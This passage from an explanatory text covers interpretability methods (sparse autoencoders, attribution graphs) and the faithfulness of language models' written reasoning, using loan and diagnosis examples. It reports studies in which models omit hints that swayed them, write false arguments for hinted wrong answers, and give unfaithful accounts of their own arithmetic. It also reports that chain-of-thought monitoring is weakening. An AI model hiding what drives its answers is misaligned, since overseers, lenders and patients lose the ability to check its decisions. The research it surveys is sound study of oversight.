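Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. The network might encode self-employment from an applicant's bank statements without this affecting its output. Researchers test this by intervening on the network, which means changing an activation, letting the rest of the network run and observing the output. In the toy loan network whose output was 1.2 × A − 0.5 × B + 0.1, the refused applicant had A = 0.7 and B = 1.45, which gave 0.215. Setting A to 0 gives −0.625, so the network now approves the loan. Setting B to 0 gives 0.94, so the network still refuses it.

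So the refusal depended on unit A. But an intervention can create a combination of activations that no real applicant's data would produce, and the network's response may not show how it handles ordinary cases.

### Splitting activations into features

To build a probe, researchers must already know which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder finds candidates without being told. It is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of "features" from a long dictionary, with only a few features active at a time:

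`f = max(0, W_enc · x + b_enc)`

`x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec`

`minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ`

Here *x* is the list of activations, *f* holds the strength of each feature, and *x̂* is the reconstruction of *x* from the features. The first term of the objective penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises active features, weighted by λ. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this second penalty, called an L1 penalty, as the typical choice. Other versions instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features. *Glyph* (2026), which applies the method to medical images, reports and laboratory results, does this with a dictionary of 8,192 features.

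Suppose the dictionary for the lender's two units has one feature each for missed payments, house moves and self-employment. If both units are at 0.7, the autoencoder can rebuild them perfectly with either self-employment at 1 or missed payments and house moves at 0.7 each. The penalty is λ for the first and 1.4λ for the second, so training favours the first. That is usually right if self-employment is common and the combination is rare. But an applicant with a few missed payments and house moves will be wrongly labelled self-employed.

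An autoencoder describes activations at one point in the network without showing how the next layer transforms them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders for this purpose. A transcoder reads what enters a layer and predicts what comes out, so its features can stand in for the layer's own units. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. Their features read from one layer, ℓ, and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

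`a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))`

`ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) · a(ℓ′), summed over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ`

`loss = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ × Σ tanh(c × ‖W_dec,i‖ × aᵢ)`

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero, and *y* is the layer's real output. The loss again combines reconstruction error with a penalty for active features. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very strong feature adds little more to the penalty than a fairly strong one, so the penalty roughly counts the active features. The researchers choose λ and *c*.

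Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features. On average, about 235 were active for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The reconstruction error was 21.7%.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph links features from the input to the output for a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build one as follows:

1. Replace the units in the model's processing layers with transcoder features.
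2. Add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one, so that the totals match exactly.
3. Freeze the attention patterns, which determine the earlier words from which the model draws information.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
5. Remove the nodes and links that hardly affect the output.

The contribution of a source feature *s* to a target *t* is

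`A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)`

where *a* is the source's strength and *w* is the weight of all the direct paths between them. If a feature has a strength of 2 and the weight is 0.3, it contributes 0.6. All the contributions to a feature add up to its total input, much as the curves do in an additive model, but the weights hold only for this prompt.

The full graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the amount of behaviour the graph explains by a fifth. In one example, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. This score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features that are still in the graph. Researchers then label each remaining feature by reading text that activates it, and group features that play similar roles.

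### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have done this by recalling a fixed association between the two cities or by first identifying the state.

The graph contained both routes. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated a group of features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and this group together activated features for saying "Austin". The other route was a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

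A graph describes a stand-in for the model, built from transcoder features, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions on the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the capital-naming features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming features instead, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

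The researchers then tried to change the intermediate conclusion directly. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found California features where the Texas ones had been. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still named Dallas.

This is good evidence that the answer depends on an internal representation of the state. It resembles changing one conclusion in MYCIN's record and seeing the effect on later rules. When the researchers swapped in places that were not US states, however, some of those features had to be activated more strongly to change the answer.

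### How the model adds 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, its features form two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other works like a memorised table for the last digit, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Combining their results gives 95.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this account by suppressing the features for the 6 in 36. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 made it answer 91, while the same logic predicts 92, so the account is probably incomplete.

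Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it got its answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, a separate process from learning to add.

The model's explanation is plausible, and the schoolbook method soundly justifies the answer 95. The explanation is still unfaithful, but a teacher who checked only the written working would find nothing wrong with it. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) tries to automate comparing written reasoning with traced features.

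The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model did less obvious arithmetic, such as predicting the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

### How the graph compares with MYCIN's history tree

Both records link a conclusion to earlier steps, but they differ in almost every other respect:

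| | MYCIN's history tree | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Who named the steps | The experts who wrote the rules | Researchers or a language model, afterwards |
| What it describes | The rules the program tried | A stand-in for the model |
| What it omits | The interpreter's code and the early drug-choice procedure | Inactive features, the causes of attention patterns and whatever is in the error terms |
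| Time to read one case | The time it takes to type WHY or HOW | Usually 1–2 hours, plus tests |
| How often it helps | It covers every consultation | About a quarter of the prompts tried |

Lindsey and colleagues estimated the last two figures for attribution graphs. They describe their published cases as successes but say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

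MYCIN computed with the same terms it displayed, whereas people name the features in a graph afterwards and can get the names wrong. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and they found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on text examples alone. For instance, they had taken the feature for adding 6 and 9 to mean that the sum ends in 5. Researchers cannot run such an exhaustive check on a feature that seems to represent an illness or a risk of default.

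The error terms can also be large. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt through features, and the rest came from error terms, which have no traceable cause. In another case, the model refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malware. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

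MYCIN could explain why it had *not* concluded that an organism was *Streptococcus*. An attribution graph normally includes only active features, so researchers have to guess which inactive ones might have mattered, for example by comparing two similar prompts.

Frozen attention causes a different gap in the graphs. When the model was asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, it picked option B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to a feature marking B as the correct option, but did not show how the model had identified the correct year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

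The stand-in may also reach the right output by a different route from the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a small logical network whose steps the researchers knew. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with parallel single steps, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. If the same thing happened with the Dallas prompt, the Texas step could be missing from the graph even though the model still used it. The California swap is therefore better evidence than the graph, and a graph without an intermediate conclusion is weak evidence that the model skipped one.

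### The dispute over sparse features

If sparse features match the concepts a network uses, probes built on them should work well. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared such probes with ordinary probes on the raw activations and found no consistent advantage to using sparse features.

The features are also less stable than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active for all twelve. Larger dictionaries made the features even narrower. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) studied a model trained on health records and found that only 21% of features recurred when they repeated the training from a different random start. They advise readers to treat individual features as illustrations.

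One reply is that probing is the wrong test. Lindsey and colleagues accept that a simple probe may be enough once someone has a hypothesis, but argue that finding the hypothesis is often the hardest part. Few people, for example, would have thought to probe for a feature that adds numbers ending in 6 and 9. Lindsey and colleagues deal with narrow features by manually grouping related ones.

Another response is to do without the autoencoder. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that a small number of the model's own units can account for a behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoder features did clearly better than raw units on their measures, so the question remains unsettled. Anthropic has kept using autoencoders, and its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool and presents a new version.

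The argument from discovery is convincing for researchers, who can test each idea with an intervention. It is less reassuring for an auditor, because if two auditors trained separate autoencoders on the health-record model, most of the features in one audit might have no counterpart in the other.

### Automatic labels and newer methods

Calculating a graph is now quick. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports times from a few seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion weights to a minute or two for one with 14 billion. Most of the work is labelling and grouping the features.

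Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave this job to a language model, GPT-5 mini, which cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a larger one. They tested it on 100 questions like the Dallas one, using graphs from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. GPT-5 mini found the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. In two others it missed the relevant features, and in the last the pruned graph contained none. Suppressing the groups it found made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

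To test whether the groups were coherent, a language model read a description of a group and tried to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 81% of the time with automatic groups of roughly the size that people make, 67% with human groups and 22% with random ones. In a second test, based on passages of text, automatic and human groups scored almost the same. A coherent group can still have an imprecise label. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture the known structure, so this method might well have missed the two paths behind 36 + 59.

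Length is another practical limit. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to predict whether AI-written code is correct, skipped prompts longer than 550 characters, about the length of a short paragraph. A loan file or patient record is usually much longer.

Two newer methods from Anthropic produce words directly. The first, the Jacobian lens, appeared in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates, on average over a thousand prompts, how a small change in a layer's activations would alter the words the model later produces. Researchers can then list the words an activation makes more likely. In one test, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Through successive layers, the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine" and then "seven".

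This looks very much like a trace, and interventions support this reading. When the model had chosen soccer as a sport to name, swapping the lens's directions for soccer and rugby made it answer "Rugby". But the basic lens covers only concepts with single-token names, and the part of the activations it describes accounts for at most 10% of their variation.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, go further and produce whole paragraphs. One language model describes an activation in text, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone:

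`minimise ‖h − rebuild(describe(h))‖²`

The rebuilt activations capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

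The descriptions also contain false details. For a passage about a dynasty, a description might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and check them by other means.

### Attempts on medical models

Researchers have begun to apply these tools to models that work with medical data. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, found that ten sparse features could preserve up to 87.8% of an image model's performance on later tasks. A language model labelled the features. *PSF-Med* (2026) uses sparse features to investigate why MedGemma, a medical model that reads images and text, changes its answer when someone rewords the question.

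The features can be hard to name. In the health-record model that Sainsbury and colleagues studied, nearly half the features in the first layer responded to a single type of entry. Deeper in the network, a typical feature responded to about 30 types from several clinical categories, a mixture that may have no obvious medical name.

Lindsey and colleagues traced a few diagnostic suggestions by Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, a woman 30 weeks pregnant had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes. When asked which other symptom to check for, the model suggested visual disturbances. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, although the word was not in the prompt. The pregnancy and blood pressure features contributed most to these features. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the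 model instead suggested asking about reduced appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem.

A doctor could use such a trace to see which diagnosis led to the suggestion and which findings contributed to that diagnosis. But this example was a textbook case. In another example, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. That question helps to distinguish heart failure from a blocked coronary artery. Features for both conditions were active, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared the two.

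## Written reasoning from language models as a trace

Attribution graphs are slow to read and help with only a minority of prompts. A language model can also write out its working before it answers, in ordinary sentences that anyone can read at once. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. If it recorded how the model reached its answer, it would be the closest equivalent to MYCIN's trace that a neural network could produce.

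### How a model produces its working

A language model writes one token at a time. The network runs once on all the text so far, including what it has already written, and gives every possible next token a probability. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The working and the answer both come out of this loop:

`c ~ M(· | x)`

`y ~ M(· | x, c)`

The notation comes from *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025). *x* is the question, *c* is the written reasoning, *y* is the answer, and ~ means that the software draws the text from the probabilities given by the model M.

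Writing helps the model because a single run passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence. To multiply 48 by 27, a model can write that 48 × 20 is 960 and 48 × 7 is 336. Every later run then takes both numbers as input, and only the addition remains.

Suppose a lender gives a language model its two rules and the application form. The model might write: "Two missed payments and a debt of 15 make the risk high. An income of 30 is under 35, so refuse." This looks like the two-line trace from the rule-based system, but that system cannot refuse without step 1, and the language model can. Its answer depends on *x* as well as *c*, so the refusal could come straight from the form, or from a postcode that does not appear in the reasoning. The model could even set out a good case for approval and then refuse.

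*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes written reasoning as an intermediate representation that a model learns because it helps to produce the output. On this view, the content of the text depends on the pressures that shaped it in training. If training rewards only correct answers, it favours whatever text leads to them, and an accurate description of the computation is at best a by-product. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described the schoolbook method, but tracing the network showed that the model had used a different one. Most researchers who want to know how often such mismatches occur use tests that take less work than tracing, in which they change the text and look at the answer.

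### Planted hints

In one such test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to the hinted option, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. For example, if hints changed 40 answers and the reasoning mentioned them in 10 of those cases, the rate of mention would be 25%.

Anthropic researchers ran this test on two models in April 2025, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026). On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false arguments for the wrong answer instead of mentioning the hint. This is worse than only leaving the hint out, because a reader who trusts the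 argument also ends up with a false belief about the subject.

Zaman and Srivastava repeated the hint test on three smaller models. Their hints were a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option, a line of metadata containing the answer, and black squares marking an option. In every combination of model, hint and question set, at least 80% of the responses that followed the hint did not mention it. Of the responses that followed the metadata or the black squares, almost none mentioned them.

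But they dispute what such figures prove. A few sentences cannot list everything that influenced a computation spread across a whole network, so reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. Suppose someone leaves a note on a loan file saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. The model writes three sentences about the applicant's missed payments, does not mention the note, and refuses the loan. If the note made the model concentrate on the missed payments, and that led to the refusal, the three sentences describe steps that did produce the decision.

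Zaman and Srivastava looked for cases like this by running other tests on responses that had failed the hint test. In one, they replaced the reasoning with three dots and asked for the answer again. If the answer changed, the reasoning had mattered. This happened with over 20% of the responses in many settings, and up to 60% in one. In another test, they altered the model's weights until it had unlearned a single step of the reasoning, then checked whether its answer changed. For one of the three models, at least half of the responses they could test contained a step that mattered. They also used causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of a hint's effect that passes through the reasoning from the part that reaches the answer directly. Some of the effect passed through reasoning that never named the hint.

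They also argue, less convincingly, that if hints go unmentioned only because the text is short, a model that writes several responses should mention the hint in at least one. With the professor hint, a small Google model did so almost 90% of the time when it had 16 attempts. But a model that mentions a hint in just 13% of its responses would also reach 89% over 16 attempts, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89, and a refused applicant gets only one letter. With the metadata and the black squares, extra attempts made little difference, which suggests that some influences almost never reach the text.

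Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. How much this matters depends on who is reading. A loan officer who asks whether the missed payments counted against the applicant gets a true answer. The applicant would probably object to the manager's note, but can't learn about it from the reasoning.

### When the reasoning is necessary but incomplete

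Hint tests are also flawed because the model might have given the hinted answer without the hint, as *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out. Language models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a change of answer after a hint may be due to chance.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, allow for this by running each case about a thousand times or more with a piece of information and as many times without it. They then calculate

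`R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁`

where p₁ is the share of correct answers with the information and p₀ is the share without it. Suppose a model diagnoses a patient correctly in 500 of 1,000 runs when the prompt gives the patient's sex, and in 400 of 1,000 when it doesn't. R is then 100 ÷ 500, or 20%. At least a fifth of the correct answers must have depended on the patient's sex, assuming that the model can't get there without that information more often than it did when the information was missing. If the reasoning uses the patient's sex in fewer than a fifth of the correct responses, it must be leaving out some of that influence.

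One of their tests asked models to choose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient, such as hormone levels and medication. In the main results, which were for the model Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine", which refers to a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never included either as a reason. Models often start by repeating the patient's details, and the researchers did not count this repetition as giving a reason.

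The researchers counted only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without any written reasoning, so it needed the text to reach the diagnosis. This rules out a common explanation for such omissions, which is that the model has already settled on an answer and writes the reasoning afterwards to justify it.

They also tested how the patient's sex affected the answer. They took reasoning that a model had written when the prompt didn't mention the sex, then added the sex to the prompt at the point where the model had reached a diagnosis. This produced only about 7% of the full effect, so most of the influence must have come earlier, through small changes in how the model wrote its reasoning. The note on the loan file could affect the answer in the same way, without being visible in any single sentence.

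A patient's sex may well be a legitimate factor in a diagnosis, but a doctor who reads the reasoning would want to know that it affected the diagnosis. The same method could apply to a lender's model, where it would be more serious if an applicant's sex made refusal more likely without appearing in the text.

The result has limits. The largest model in the study had 31 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models probably have. The method can't show that a fact had no influence, so a model could get a perfect score if its explanations cited every fact. It also can't identify which individual responses a fact influenced. In the invented example, 100 of the 500 correct diagnoses are due to the patient's sex, but nobody can tell which 100. A hospital could learn from this test that its model has a problem, but a patient would learn very little about their own diagnosis.

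### Removing the reasons a model cites

The hint and thyroid tests look for influences that are missing from the text. It is also possible to start with the reasons the text does give and check whether they matter. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered and listed the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The score is

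`cited concepts whose removal changed the answer ÷ all cited concepts`

and the average was 23.3%, or just over one concept in five.

One of the questions describes a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart instead of two. Her mother took lithium in early pregnancy and had a history of alcohol use disorder. The question asks what doctors are most likely to find when they examine the baby further. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, chose a low level of parathyroid hormone. It reasoned that the baby had DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition that can cause all of this. The removals went as follows:

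| Cited concept | Answer after removal | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal facial features | Unchanged | Unused |
| Heart defect | Changed to a sign of a blocked bowel | Causal |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged | Unused |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Causal |
| Low parathyroid function | Changed | Causal |

The score is 3 out of 5, or 0.6. But the last two concepts are the model's conclusions, not findings about the baby, and neither appears in the case description printed in the paper, so it is unclear what the researchers removed. Without those two concepts, the score would be 1 out of 3.

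Abnormal facial features could also be a real reason that the test missed. A small jaw and a cleft palate both fit DiGeorge syndrome, but so does the heart defect, which was still in the question when the researchers removed the facial features. For example, a lender might refuse anyone who has missed two payments or owes more than 10,000. If an applicant meets both conditions, a rule trace would correctly list both grounds. But if an auditor removes either one, the lender still refuses, so both count as unused and an accurate trace scores 0 out of 2. The auditor would have to remove both grounds at once to see that they matter. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that their test can leave such overlapping evidence in place, and they suggest removing several concepts together in future work.

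The test can also err in the other direction, because an answer may change for no good reason. When the researchers reworded the newborn question without changing its medical content, GPT-4o-mini changed its answer in one of three versions. The models weren't fully consistent even when the question stayed the same. The last column below is 100% minus the consistency that Bolla and colleagues measured over ten runs of each question.

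| Model | Removals that changed the answer | Runs that departed from the usual answer with nothing removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller version) | 33% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 17% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 8% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 4% |
| MiniMax | 13% | 9% |

Removing a concept changed MedGemma's answer clearly more often than expected by chance. OpenBioLLM changed its answer about as often when no concept was removed, so its 28% rate of changed answers is almost no evidence of its reasons.

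Both problems help explain the study's strangest result, that reasons cited for correct answers scored lower (0.212) than those cited for incorrect ones (0.398). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then add plausible medical language. This may happen, but there is another possible explanation for the scores. A question that a model gets right may well contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so removing one doesn't change the answer. A wrong answer is often unstable, so almost any edit can change it. In line with this, scores were lower for models and questions with more consistent answers, and higher for difficult questions than for easy ones.

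The study also found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. This is discouraging for a hospital that hopes to check one model's reasons against another's. However, runs of the same model also shared only about 3% to 14% of their cited concepts. Either the models' stated reasons change a lot between runs, or the comparison counts different wordings of the same concept as different reasons. In both cases, the list a doctor sees is only one of many that the model might have produced.

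This makes 23.3% a poor estimate of how many of the reasons were faithful, but it doesn't show that they were faithful. The removal test is most informative when the model is consistent and the evidence doesn't overlap. A hospital that uses the test should first measure how often the model's answer changes when nothing is removed.

### Harder problems without written steps

Written reasoning is most likely to reveal how a model reached an answer when the model couldn't have solved the problem without writing the reasoning out. The range of such problems is shrinking.

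The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before their release. It measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working, and rated difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a wider weakening of the properties that let people oversee AI systems. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of these changes have come faster than they expected.

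OpenAI found the same trend in its own models, from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, OpenAI attributes the decline in transparency to the models' growing abilities, as well as to their architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing power. Earlier OpenAI research found that a smaller model with long written reasoning could sometimes match a larger one that wrote less. The smaller model is easier to check but needs more computation, so a company that handles millions of requests has a financial reason to choose the larger one.

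Ordinary improvements in training may be enough to let models do more without writing out their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that the better a model predicts text after its initial training, the more it can later do without written reasoning. This makes sense if a better network gets more done in a single run.

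A change of architecture could add to the effect. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites press reports that GPT-6 Astra is a "looped transformer", a network that passes its activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token. This lets it carry out more steps between words. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the reports, but it has said that the model can complete a "greatly expanded" set of tasks without written reasoning. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also reported difficulties with their newest models, though Google describes the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon as still legible and informative.

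The 40-minute figure is for mathematics and may not carry over to medicine or lending. Still, many decisions that people make with software take much less time than that. A clerk can apply the two lending rules in seconds, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much older model, could already get from Dallas to Texas to Austin without writing down "Texas". If a current model writes two sentences before it refuses a loan, it probably didn't need them to reach the decision. The sentences could still be accurate, but the lender can't conclude that they are by assuming the model had to write out its reasoning.

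### What customers receive

Many organisations use these models through a vendor's service, and the vendor decides how much of the reasoning they get to see. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the vendors' documentation as it stood on 22 May 2026:

| Vendor | What a customer's software can receive |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The full text, a summary or only a signature, depending on the setting |
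| OpenAI | A summary |
| Google (Vertex AI) | Only a signature; the full text appears in Google's own web console |

A signature is a code that the vendor uses to check that its own model wrote the reasoning a customer sends back in a later request, and that nobody has altered it. The customer can't read anything in the signature, so a hospital that stored only signatures would have no reasons to show a patient.

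A summary gives the customer something to read, but it adds another step at which reasons can be lost. If the model's reasoning is twenty pages long and mentions the patient's age once, a two-paragraph summary could easily leave it out. A reader who finds no mention of age in the summary can't tell whether the model ignored it, used it without writing it down, or wrote about it in a passage that the summary omitted.

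Davies and Bearman say vendors withhold the full text of a model's reasoning because competitors could use it to train their own models and because it sometimes contains dangerous information. These reasons are understandable, but withholding the text makes it harder for customers to test what they are buying. A lender can always delete a fact from the application and run the model again. But to check whether the reasoning mentions that fact, the lender needs the reasoning itself, and to replace the reasoning with three dots, it also needs control over what the model reads before answering. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has both. This is partly why so much of the research uses small open models, so its figures may not apply to the models that most customers use.

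According to Ansari, Anthropic and OpenAI both tell customers how many tokens of reasoning a request used. They report this count because they charge for those tokens. The count can't show what the reasons were, but if it is close to zero, the customer knows that the model wrote out hardly any reasoning for its answer.

### What written reasoning is still good for

Researchers who study these failures mostly still want people to read the text. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this practice an imperfect but promising way to oversee AI systems, and warn that changes in how companies develop models could destroy it. OpenAI reports in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than looking only at its actions and outputs. That work predates GPT-6 Astra, but AISI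 also still considers the text useful where a task needs long reasoning.

The case for relying on written reasoning is strongest in tasks that a model can't do without writing. Suppose an applicant has debts in eleven accounts and three currencies, and the model has to convert them all and add them up. If it can't do this in a single run, the intermediate totals have to appear somewhere, most likely in the text. A loan officer can check them there, and a wrong exchange rate would be a good explanation for a wrong total. The influence of a postcode, however, doesn't require intermediate steps, so it can affect the answer at any point, or shape the whole argument, without a sentence about it.

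Bürger and colleagues similarly propose that written reasoning becomes reliable about a factor once the model has to work on that factor specifically for many consecutive runs. In earlier experiments that probably met this condition, readers could almost always detect what they were looking for. But nobody has yet established how many runs it takes, and models will need fewer as they improve.

The presence of a reason in the text is also better evidence than its absence. If a model writes that an applicant's district makes default more likely, the lender should investigate, even though the removal test might show that the district did not change this decision. If the model never mentions the district, the lender has learned little about whether it mattered, as the thyroid study shows. To rule it out, the lender would have to change the district in many applications and compare the decisions,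 which is the kind of audit Kroll recommends.

Companies may also be able to make a model's written reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* argues that developers should train models to write reasoning that reveals what they are doing, instead of hoping that they will. Its method largely restored this kind of reasoning in models that had lost it through earlier training, and also improved it in models that had not. Such training could teach a model to control what its reasoning reveals, and avoiding this is one of the paper's aims.

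Some readers don't need the text to be faithful. A doctor considering a model's suggested diagnosis can check the findings the text cites against the patient's file, and its argument against medical knowledge. If both hold up, the doctor has a justification for the diagnosis, even if the model reached it another way. A loan applicant who suspects discrimination can't use the text like this, because the lender's model could write a sound argument for refusing them and still have approved someone else with the same income, debts and missed payments.

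## Combining language models with explicit rules and cited evidence

A lender can largely prevent this by not letting the language model make the decision. The model reads the applicant's letters and bank statements and fills in three fields: income 30, debt 15, missed payments 2. The two written rules then produce the refusal, and the model writes a letter giving the result. Everyone with the same three values gets the same decision, and the lender has a rule trace, though it has the gaps that Clancey found in such traces. But the model still chooses the values. If it counts a disputed payment as missed, the rules refuse the loan and the trace still looks correct.

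### One patient's route through MedDEx

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, apply this division of labour to medical guidelines. Their system, MedDEx, works in four steps:

`(ŝ, e) = M(READ, x, P)`

`s = ŝ ∪ F(e)`

`O = R(s)`

`y = M(WRITE, x, s, G_O)`

Here *x* is the patient's record, M is the language model and P is the list of conditions used in the guideline. The model picks values (*ŝ*) for these conditions from a fixed list and extracts raw evidence (*e*), such as the size of a tumour. The rules F compute further conditions from that evidence, which completes the patient state *s*. The rule executor R then follows the guideline's decision graph, testing conditions at each branch, and returns O, the options the guideline permits. The model writes the plan *y* using only the part of the guideline that covers those options.

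One of the published cases is a patient whose surgeon had already removed a lung tumour:

| Stage | Done by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Condition values | Model | Tumour removed: yes; mutation: EGFR L858R |
| Raw evidence | Model | 1.8 cm tumour; cancer in one lymph node near the lung |
| Derived condition | Rules | Stage T1bN1M0 |
| Path through the graph | Rules | No distant spread, then surgery complete |
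| Permitted option | Rules | Follow-up treatment after surgery |
| Written plan | Model | Osimertinib for at least three years |

In the stage code, T describes the tumour, N the lymph nodes and M any distant spread. Osimertinib is a drug for cancers with this kind of mutation. The patient's own doctor had chosen the same plan.

Unlike MYCIN's trace, which ended at facts a doctor had typed in, this one ends at facts a language model has extracted. If the model had overlooked the operation, the published rules would have classed the tumour as one that surgeons could still remove, and the plan would have been for a patient awaiting surgery. Every step after the first would have been correct. A doctor who knew the patient could still find the mistake quickly, because the first row would list the tumour as not removed.

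### How often the reading is wrong

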